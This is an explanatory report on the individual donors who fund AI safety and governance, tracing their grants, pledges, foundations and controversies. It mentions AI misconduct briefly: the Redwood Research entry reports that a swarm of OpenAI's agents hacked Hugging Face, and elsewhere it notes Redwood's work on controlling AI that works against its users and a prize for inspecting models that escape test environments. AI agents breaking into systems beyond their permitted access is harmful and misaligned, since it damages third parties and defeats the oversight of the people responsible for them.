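# The major individual donors to AI safety and governance

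## What donors pay for, and three technology executives: Thiel, Musk and Schmidt

AI safety is research and other work meant to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm. AI governance covers the laws, rules, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI, and the work of designing them. Much of the money for both comes from a few rich individuals. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, mainly spends one couple's fortune. Its public grant lists for 2025 add up to about $409 million. The next largest in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running survey of the field, moved about $60 million.

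Donors pay for researchers' time, computing power, tests of AI models, policy staff and training for newcomers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a governance team and train at least 20 fellows a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Private donors came first largely because the danger was speculative, and a donor convinced by an argument can act on it without anyone else's agreement. Governments have since begun funding the work too. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, reported a £27 million pool for work on making AI systems do what people intend, partly funded by companies and philanthropies.

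Donors give through several legal vehicles. A US private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year or face a tax, as Tronco (2026) explains in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion*. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately, recommends grants later and faces no yearly payout rule. Donors get no deduction for money they put into a limited liability company, but the company can buy shares in startups, pay for lobbying and keep its grants private.

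A pledge is a stated intention to give, a commitment is a grant approved for a recipient, and a disbursement is money paid. The three amounts can differ widely. Manifund cites a report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes by September 2026, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Many people who fund AI safety or work in it belong to the movement, but Thiel, Musk and Schmidt do not.

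### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started giving when the field was little more than one small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In February 2006 he offered SIAI $100,000 in matching funds, according to *Thiel Foundation*, a secondary profile from Live Forever Club. He also joined SIAI's advisory board and took part in its Singularity Summit at Stanford that May.

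SIAI announced a $400,000 match for its next drive in May 2007, but sources disagree on how much of it Thiel funded. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* named him as the only backer, while Live Forever Club credits him with half. Half is probably right, because SIAI thanked "our matching fund donors", in the plural, in the appeal that Fight Aging! quoted.

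Thiel also tried to get other rich people to donate. At a "Breakthrough Philanthropy" evening in December 2010, his foundation offered to match each guest's gifts to eight unusual groups, including SIAI, up to $1,000 per group. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* guessed that there were 200 guests, which would make the maximum match $1.6 million across all eight groups. Nothing suggests that Thiel paid anything close to that.

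SIAI's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) in an interview that the institute's income over the past year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. His contribution was between a third and a half of that income and covered about half of the yearly costs, which the staff put at around $500,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and main researcher, earned $80,000, and the chief operating officer earned about $50,000.

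The Thiel Foundation has given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $1,627,000 in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026. The foundation is listed there as a past contributor, meaning that it has given less than $500 in the last five years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given MIRI nearly ten times as much, but Thiel's money arrived when hardly anyone else was offering any.

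Thiel gave at the time as much out of hope as out of fear. Live Forever Club describes him as a believer in the "importance and desirability" of a technological singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people take over the work of invention. SIAI suited such a donor because it proposed to develop safe AI that could improve itself and did not ask anybody to stop developing AI.

The institute later changed its mind about that, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Thiel moved in the opposite direction. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he argued that a modern Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about existential risk and the need for regulation. He gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco that autumn, and the Washington Post obtained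 recordings. In them he described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. His political argument is that only something like a world government could stop AI everywhere, and he fears such a government more than he fears the technology.

This view suits his investments. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells AI-enabled software to armies and intelligence agencies, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, was an early backer of the AI laboratory DeepMind. But the investments may not have produced the view, since Thiel was already complaining of technological stagnation in essays from 2011, while he was still providing much of MIRI's funding. He seems to have wanted faster progress all along, and to have dropped the safety movement once its best-known members called for slower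 progress.

### Elon Musk

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, paid for the first formal grant competition in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It also published an open letter, signed by leading researchers from universities and companies, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Within days Musk promised FLI $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M to support research".

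FLI set aside $6 million of this for a first round of grants and invited proposals for research projects and new centres. Nearly 300 applicants responded. Expert reviewers narrowed the field, finalists wrote fuller proposals, and a panel made the final choice in late June 2015.

Musk's terms made the money awkward to spend. Open Philanthropy explained in its account of the competition that FLI had to pay out exactly $2 million in each of three years. Most applicants wanted equal yearly sums for one, two or three years. Any one-year project would use part of the first year's $2 million and leave the same amount in the second and third years that no other project could use. FLI could therefore spend the full $6 million only if it turned down every short project.

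Open Philanthropy's staff had followed the competition closely, with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They decided that good proposals would go unfunded without more money, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. That paid for everything in the panel's top group and for the short projects. With both donors' money, FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million.

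The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. A study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control received $136,000. One of the smallest awards, $49,310, went to the forecasting project AI Impacts. Together with a smaller grant from Oxford, it was enough to fund a part-time researcher until September 2016, as Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts*. Some winners worked on AI systems that explain their decisions. Others, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Paul Christiano, later a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, led projects on systems that learn what people want by watching how they behave.

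Open Philanthropy praised the result and was frank about the flaws. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some applicants then wondered whether the long application was worth the effort, and several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included too little work on deep learning, the method behind nearly every advanced AI system since. In hindsight, that was the programme's most serious gap. It is hard to blame Musk for it, though his $6 million cap added to the pressure on budgets.

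FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. It still credits Musk with the seed money for its first grants, but a much larger donor gave it cryptocurrency in 2021. FLI no longer takes money from companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and its *Finances* lists Musk's company SpaceXAI among them.

Musk's larger gift went to OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Reported totals for the gift vary by source and date.

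| Sum | Where it comes from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 billion | OpenAI's launch announcement, 2015 | A pledge |
| About $100 million | Musk's post on X, 2023 | A claim of money given |
| $44.6 million | Musk's second lawsuit, 2024 | A claim of money given over five years |
| $38 million | Musk's testimony, 2026 | Money given, by his own count under oath |

The first two figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, the third from Fortune (2024) and the last from Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). The $38 million figure is the one to use, and it is less than 4% of the pledge. Musk told the court that he stopped because he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. His last quarterly payment of $5 million came in May 2017, though he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, according to the courtroom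 account in techyes' *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars*.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which later took $13 billion from Microsoft. Musk sued in 2024. His lawyers argued that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by taking gifts meant for a public purpose, leaving the nonprofit a shell and enriching insiders. Musk asked for $134 billion in damages and a return to nonprofit status.

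OpenAI's lawyers answered that the $38 million came with no conditions, so there was no trust to break. They also said that Musk had backed a for-profit arm himself and was suing to hurt a competitor. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes remarks from 2017 in which Musk discussed turning the nonprofit into a corporation.

Nobody has ruled on those arguments, because the jurors answered questions only about the time limit for suing. In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, they took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026) reported. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and, according to The Decoder (2026), announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Other donors can learn from the contrast with his 2015 gift to FLI,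 which he tied to a fixed yearly schedule and whose terms nobody has disputed. He gave OpenAI several times as much, and the two sides went to trial over whether the money carried any conditions.

By then Musk had his own AI company. He founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an FLI letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the company is now racing to expand its Colossus data centres in Memphis. In 2024 and 2025 Musk repeatedly put the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at 10 to 20%. He defends building it anyway by arguing that others will do so regardless, and that an AI made to seek the truth would be safer than theirs. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that each side accused the other during the trial of caring too little about safety.

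His charitable money has mostly gone elsewhere. The Musk Foundation holds about $16 billion and gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, down from a record $474 million the year before. Tronco went through its tax filing:

- More than $310 million went to The Foundation, another Musk nonprofit, which runs a school in Bastrop, Texas.
- Regional One Health Foundation in Memphis received $9.4 million for patient care.
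- Slingshot Memphis, which measures how well anti-poverty programmes work, received $5.9 million.
- A donor-advised fund at Fidelity Charitable, over which Musk has advisory control, received $20 million.

None of these is an AI safety grant. Musk could recommend one from the Fidelity account, but outsiders would have trouble tracing it to him because such funds do not publish which donor recommended each grant.

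The foundation's website still lists AI safety among its causes. The whole site is thirty-three words long, according to Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), an Italian version of an Economist article that criticises the foundation as opaque and tied to its founder's interests. Three people direct it, and Musk reports working on it for about an hour a week. In 2025 it gave away roughly 2.5% of its assets, half the usual minimum, although a foundation may make up a shortfall the following year. Musk responds to such complaints by saying that good giving is harder than it looks and that his companies are his real contribution to humanity. His record on AI safety in particular is thin, consisting of one important early gift to FLI and then the $38 million for OpenAI, which most people would now count as an investment in building AI.

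### Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, is still an active donor to AI safety, though safety is a small part of what he funds. He and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, fund Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic research. Manifund thinks the foundation's broader AI portfolio leans toward useful applications and making AI more capable. It guesses that about two of the 11 people on the foundation's AI and computing team work on safety.

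The couple's best-known AI programme, AI2050, shows the same balance. It began in 2022 with a commitment of $125 million over five years, and it gives fellowships to academics. Its list of research problems comes from imagining that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050 and asking what people had to solve along the way. The list includes keeping AI safe and under human control, using AI for scientific discovery, and spreading its economic gains. Fellows may work on any of these problems, so the whole $125 million should not be counted as safety money.

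The dedicated safety programme is much smaller. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced a little over $10 million for 27 projects, or about $370,000 each. It announced another 21 in early 2026, on systems that use extra computing power while working out an answer, but did not publish a total. During 2026 it invited proposals on the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and the safety of many AI agents acting together. It ran the call on AI agents with Google DeepMind and others, who together offered up to $10 million.

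Manifund estimates that the foundation's safety grants will reach about $20 million in 2026. That estimate deserves some caution, because by November 1 all three calls had closed and Schmidt Sciences had named no winners, although it had promised decisions on two of them in the summer. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and the Schmidt Sciences website listed no successor. The only total the foundation itself has published is the $10 million from 2025.

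Schmidt Sciences also funds some work jointly with other donors. It has backed the AI Security Institute's £27 million grant pool since the start, and FAR.AI counts it among its principal supporters. Neither the institute nor FAR.AI has published Schmidt's share. The pool drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded 60 grants. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.

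Schmidt has had more influence on AI policy than on safety research. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress that urged the federal government to spend far more on AI to stay ahead of China. He then founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continues the commission's work. Throughout this period he invested in AI companies and held a large stake in Google's parent company. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2022 CNBC reported that he had invested in AI startups while leading the commission, and ethics specialists told the network that this was a conflict of interest. His spokesperson replied that Schmidt had followed all the disclosure rules. Both claims can be true, because the rules did not require the commission to make members' disclosures public.

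His fullest statement on the danger is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop any country that races to build superintelligence, and they could do so by means ranging from cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It advises governments to keep the threat of sabotage credible, keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and build their own chip manufacturing. It also warns the United States against a secret crash programme to build superintelligence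 first, since China would notice and respond.

Whether this works depends on how well rivals can see each other's progress. AI progress is harder to detect than a missile launch because it is gradual and much of it comes from better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. A government that cannot tell how advanced its rival's AI is may strike too early or too late. The paper answers that frontier training still needs huge data centres and large staffs, which spies can watch and infiltrate, and that states could agree in advance on which steps would provoke which response. This answer becomes weaker as reaching each level of capability takes less computing power.

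## The largest long-running donors: Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn

Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn have funded AI safety for more than a decade, and in 2025 they probably supplied most of the field's private money. By contrast, Thiel stopped giving to AI safety, Musk turned to building AI himself, and Schmidt funds safety as a sideline.

### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz made his fortune by co-founding Facebook. He and Tuna, his wife, started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 before deciding what it should fund. Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that most people told the couple to follow their passions, which "didn't get us very far". They worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell, rather than hiring staff, on a joint project to compare causes and recommend grants. The project was first called GiveWell Labs and then Open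 Philanthropy, and it became independent of GiveWell in 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to signal that it now works for other donors too. The couple have given away more than $5 billion.

Good Ventures still has no staff of its own. Coefficient's grantmakers investigate projects and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Tuna chairs Coefficient, but the couple's main power is over the budget, because they can refuse to fund a whole field.

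Coefficient started funding AI safety in 2015. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. These figures cover technical safety research, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). Coefficient's public grant lists instead show $409 million for 2025, but they combine an AI fund with a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and Manifund found that they omit some of the largest recent grants. All of these sums are commitments, and recipients will get much of the money over several years.

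The jump in 2026 was bigger than Coefficient had planned. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping new organisations start. By September, the total was on course to nearly triple. Staff had come to think that AI could transform the world within a few years. They also expected many new donors and wanted organisations to start hiring early enough to use the new donors' money well.

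The best-known early grant was the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy committed to OpenAI in 2017, nearly as much as Musk gave. Open Philanthropy wanted to influence a leading laboratory from the inside, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant helped build OpenAI, but Moskovitz later fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, and he now wants to slow the company down.

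Open Philanthropy had better results with a much smaller grant. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS cohorts have grown from five fellows to about 100, and the programme reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

The largest grants of 2026 went to research organisations:

- Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, received a commitment of $160 million. It works on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. This is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever.
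- Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. It studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach, as Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported.
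- Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, is to get $68 million over three years. That is more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

In AI governance, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies.

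In 2024 the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, decided to stop funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported. These included research on whether AI systems could have welfare, work on the suffering of wild animals and invertebrates, and parts of the rationalist community, which grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. Moskovitz explained in online comments that unusual grants took up his time and attention and hurt his reputation. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, was one of the groups that lost a major funder.

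Two years later Moskovitz was giving to the same circle without going through Coefficient. MIRI had tried to raise $6 million in December 2025 and got $3.4 million. Early in 2026 he gave it $10 million (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026), about six times everything the Thiel Foundation ever gave it. He is also listed as funding $29.03 million of the 2026 grants organised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which until then had mainly distributed Tallinn's money. He planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share the cost of grants. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, called the list of funders tentative and said Moskovitz might give $10 million over the first year if the round went well. By November the platform named him as a funder but no longer gave his amount.

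The MIRI figure is money received, the SFF figure is a set of recommendations, and the Lightcone figure was a plan, so their $44 million sum is not a total of direct gifts.

Moskovitz has become blunter about the dangers of AI. In 2023 he signed the statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic went public, he told The New York Times that the company and the other frontier laboratories should "slow down and stop racing". *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts the article.

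Tuna took longer to worry about AI. For most of her time as a donor she cared most about global health, and she told Stanford PACS that she was glad to have colleagues working on AI safety but did not fully share their urgency. She changed her mind because she saw AI keep improving year after year and trusted the people who followed it most closely, not because of any single argument.

Many people, including some who want the field to succeed, dislike how much of it depends on this one fortune. No other funder is nearly as large as Coefficient, so a researcher whose ideas its staff find unpromising has few other sources of large grants. The 2024 withdrawal showed that even convincing the staff may not be enough.

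The complaint is sharper in Washington. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Senate offices and federal departments. Critics told Politico that the network was steering lawmakers toward remote catastrophes and licensing rules that would protect the leading laboratories, some of which had close ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon replied that its funder had no say in which fellows it chose or where they worked. Moskovitz is also one of the biggest donors to the Democratic Party, which is a disadvantage for his grantees when they deal with Republicans.

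Berger defends the funding by arguing that somebody has to build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that companies should not regulate themselves. He told Smith that Redwood and similar groups would not exist without philanthropy. This is a good argument for philanthropic funding, but it does not address the complaint that the money comes from one place.

Coefficient's other donors are a better answer. They gave over $200 million in 2025, more than double the year before, but that was about a fifth of Coefficient's giving and covered every cause, including global health. Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons help differently, by relying on evaluators he does not employ. Several of those evaluators, though, belong to the same small community as the grantees. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, both evaluate grants for Lightcone Commons. This spreads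 the decisions among more people, but it would do more good if they disagreed more about basic questions.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was one of the founding engineers of Skype. In 2007, after selling his shares, he came across an online essay by Yudkowsky predicting that superintelligence would end human civilisation within thirty years. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings, put them in order and format them for his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed Yudkowsky, and the two met for four hours at a Panera Bread near San Francisco. Afterwards Tallinn wrote MIRI, then still called SIAI, a cheque for $5,000. He had given it more than $600,000 by 2018, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*

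Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead traced Tallinn's concern to his early investment in DeepMind. The Yudkowsky account fits the dates better, since Tallinn met Yudkowsky in about 2009 and DeepMind was founded in 2010.

In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave it nearly $200,000. Its researchers study nuclear war, climate change and biological weapons as well as AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that these other risks were "really just gateway drugs", meaning that people drawn in by a familiar danger might then become interested in AI. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which ran the grant competition that Musk paid for. He has also invested in AI companies, and he led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

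In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn publicly committed to making donations from 2020 to 2024. He kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency and tied the amount to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. For 2024, he pledged 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. The low was $2,100, so the pledge came to $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants to final recipients, 21% more than he had pledged, plus $2 million for administration and software.

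Using the lowest price reduced the amount Tallinn had to give. Ether reached about $4,000 during 2024, and he would have owed around $80 million at that price. But the rule also kept him from promising money that a crash could wipe out, and he gave well over the amount it required. Few donors publish a target that anyone can check against market prices. A reader asked whether he had an endgame, given how soon he thought AI might change everything. Tallinn replied that he had no plan, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

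Much of Tallinn's money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019 with a round of about $2 million. SFF has no endowment. It recruits part-time evaluators and runs their opinions through software called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator estimates how much good each extra sum given to an applicant would do. The funder makes the same kind of estimate about each evaluator, and this determines how much money that evaluator controls.

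Suppose Tallinn has $400,000 to give, the evaluators are Ana and Ben, and the applicants are a research lab and a policy group. Ana and Ben score each successive $100,000 like this:

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the lab | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Ana on the policy group | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben on the lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the policy group | 9 | 3 | 1 |

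Tallinn trusts them equally, so each controls $200,000, and the software lets them take turns. Ana's first $100,000 goes to the lab and Ben's to the policy group. On her second turn, Ana could give the lab its second $100,000, which she scores at 6. The policy group already has its first $100,000 from Ben, so she scores another $100,000 there at only 2. She picks the lab again and Ben picks the policy group again, so each applicant ends up with $200,000.

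Then the evaluators argue. If Ben convinces Ana that the lab could not use more than $100,000, she might cut her score from 6 to 1. When the software runs again, her second $100,000 moves to the policy group, leaving $100,000 for the lab and $300,000 for the policy group. Tallinn can watch the argument, change how much he trusts each evaluator, and adjust the final grants.

The lab gets money because Ana is keen, even though Ben thinks it is worthless. A committee that needed both votes would have given it nothing. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) said the system deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. This suits a field where experts disagree about what works, but it also lets one enthusiast with poor judgement waste a lot of money.

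The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Tallinn had introduced matching because applicants were competing so hard for SFF's money. The largest recommendation, just over $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how advanced AI might develop. SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, nearly all as a matching pledge. Two of MIRI's leaders were evaluators that year, but almost all of its recommendation came from evaluators in a different group.

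For the 2026 main round, Manifund reports a total of $63.13 million across 115 grants, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and the rest from Moskovitz. SFF had cut the total by about $1.4 million by mid-October and warns that details may change again. Its evaluators work in three groups, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. The Freedom group recommended $31.22 million, about half the total, compared with an expected $2 million to $4 million. Evaluators can fund applications of any kind, so the group's total does not measure funding for projects about freedom. In 2025, for example, the Freedom group recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million.

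The 2026 round had other problems. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that operates SFF's process, admitted in September that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company also declined to process some applications that evaluators had recommended. Much of the trouble seems to have been about advocacy. The company asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, and wrongly suggested in its messages that the organisations could veto the grants. It said it did not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

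One evaluator had already complained publicly, in the post *SFF is very suboptimal*, about buggy software, applications too long to read, and a job that took far more than the promised 30 hours. Applicants waited five months for a decision. The company corrected some details and pointed out that its faster "speculation grants" program had approved over $8 million in April and May. The evaluator still guessed that the round would achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Habryka built Lightcone Commons partly as a faster version of the same idea, and Tallinn offered its first round $10 million if other donors matched it.

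The caution about advocacy is in tension with Tallinn's own priorities, many of which would need new laws. He wants certification for data centres, speed limits on AI development, legal liability for harm, labelling rules, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. He also wants to fund controls built into chips, and more hopeful work such as AI that improves healthcare or helps people think. He signed the same 2023 pause letter as Musk, and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

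Tallinn's newest offer is meant to get frontier AI companies to inspect each other without waiting for a law. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections for problems such as models escaping their test environments. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders contribute.

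## Donors with cryptocurrency fortunes: Buterin, Bankman-Fried and McCaleb

Vitalik Buterin, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jed McCaleb made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, and Tallinn also holds most of his wealth in it. The best-known figure for each of the three men's giving is a poor measure of how much AI safety work he funded.

### Vitalik Buterin

Buterin co-founded Ethereum, but his largest donation came from a different cryptocurrency, which he had received unsolicited. An anonymous programmer launched Shiba Inu, a joke coin named after a dog breed, in August 2020 and claimed to have given Buterin half of the supply, according to Fortune (2021). The creators of two more dog coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, did much the same, according to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story*. They wanted to advertise that a famous programmer held their coin. By May 2021, a craze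 for such coins had pushed the listed value of Buterin's Shiba Inu into the billions of dollars.

Buterin expected Shiba Inu to crash and hurried to sell his coins. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026) retells his account of how he got access to them. He phoned his stepmother in Canada and had her read out a 78-digit number from his closet, which had to be added to another number on a paper in his backpack. He sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell. By his account, he then split the remaining Shiba Inu between CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity, and FLI. That account leaves out the largest portion, about 410 trillion coins, or roughly 41% of the supply, which he destroyed that May.

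The Future of Life Institute recorded the gift at $665.8 million. According to its *Financial Statements*, it values donations at the market price when they arrive. For a thinly traded coin, that price can be far above what a large holder could get by selling.

Many exchanges on Ethereum trade from a shared pool of two currencies and set the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1 million coins and $1 million, so a coin costs $1, and a donor gives a charity 4 million coins. The charity records a gift of $4 million. If it sells all the coins at once, the pool ends up with 5 million coins and $200,000, since 5 million × 200,000 equals 1 million × 1 million. The charity raises $800,000, a fifth of the recorded value, and the price of a coin falls to four cents.

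Selling slowly can raise more, but the charity risks new buyers never appearing between sales. If it sells 1 million coins, it gets $500,000 and the price drops to 25 cents. If new buyers then push the price back to $1, the charity can repeat the sale, and four rounds would raise $2 million.

Buterin thought FLI would get $10 million to $25 million from his coins, but he says it got about $500 million. FLI's tax return for 2021, as summarised in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, supports his figure. It lists a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. The summary does not name the assets, but if the whole loss came from Buterin's coins, they raised about $542 million. On either figure, FLI got at least three-quarters of the coins' recorded value.

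FLI turned much of the money into an endowment, though little of it appears on FLI's own balance sheet. It made $372.7 million in grants in 2022, about half of which went to two related organisations. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a compilation of tax data, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation. The recipients of the other $185 million are harder to trace. FLI also lost $150.8 million on its investments that year.

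The Lightcone Foundation (unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong) had four directors in 2022, according to the tax data on Siviq: Max Tegmark (FLI's president), his wife Mihaela Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre (FLI's executive director) and Jaan Tallinn. All four were also on FLI's board. The foundation now pays for most of what FLI does. In 2025 it supplied $45.2 million, more than 99% of FLI's income. FLI ended that year with only $5.7 million in assets, so anyone who looked at its accounts alone would think Buterin's gift was nearly gone.

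FLI's spending jumped from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Marketing and communications tripled to $5.8 million, and grants came to $26.7 million. FLI's public list of 2025 grants has just eight entries, which Manifund adds up to $7.08 million, because FLI made many other grants through calls for proposals that it lists separately. The three largest of the eight were:

- $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which does research on reducing the risks of advanced AI and promotes its findings.
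- $1.95 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and tries to shape policy.
- $1 million for HITRECORD, a media company, to make online content about the risks of AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* also describes support for a faith-based project in Utah, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project and a fellowship for people starting policy careers in Europe. FLI has paused the PhD fellowship named after Buterin and took no applications in autumn 2026. The fellowship covers five years of tuition and pays students in the US, Britain and Canada $40,000 a year, according to Granted AI.

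Critics had already questioned FLI's judgement. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected to Nya Dagbladet, a far-right newspaper. FLI said it had withdrawn the offer after looking into the group and had paid nothing. Other critics, such as the philosopher Émile Torres, object to putting distant catastrophes ahead of the harm AI already does.

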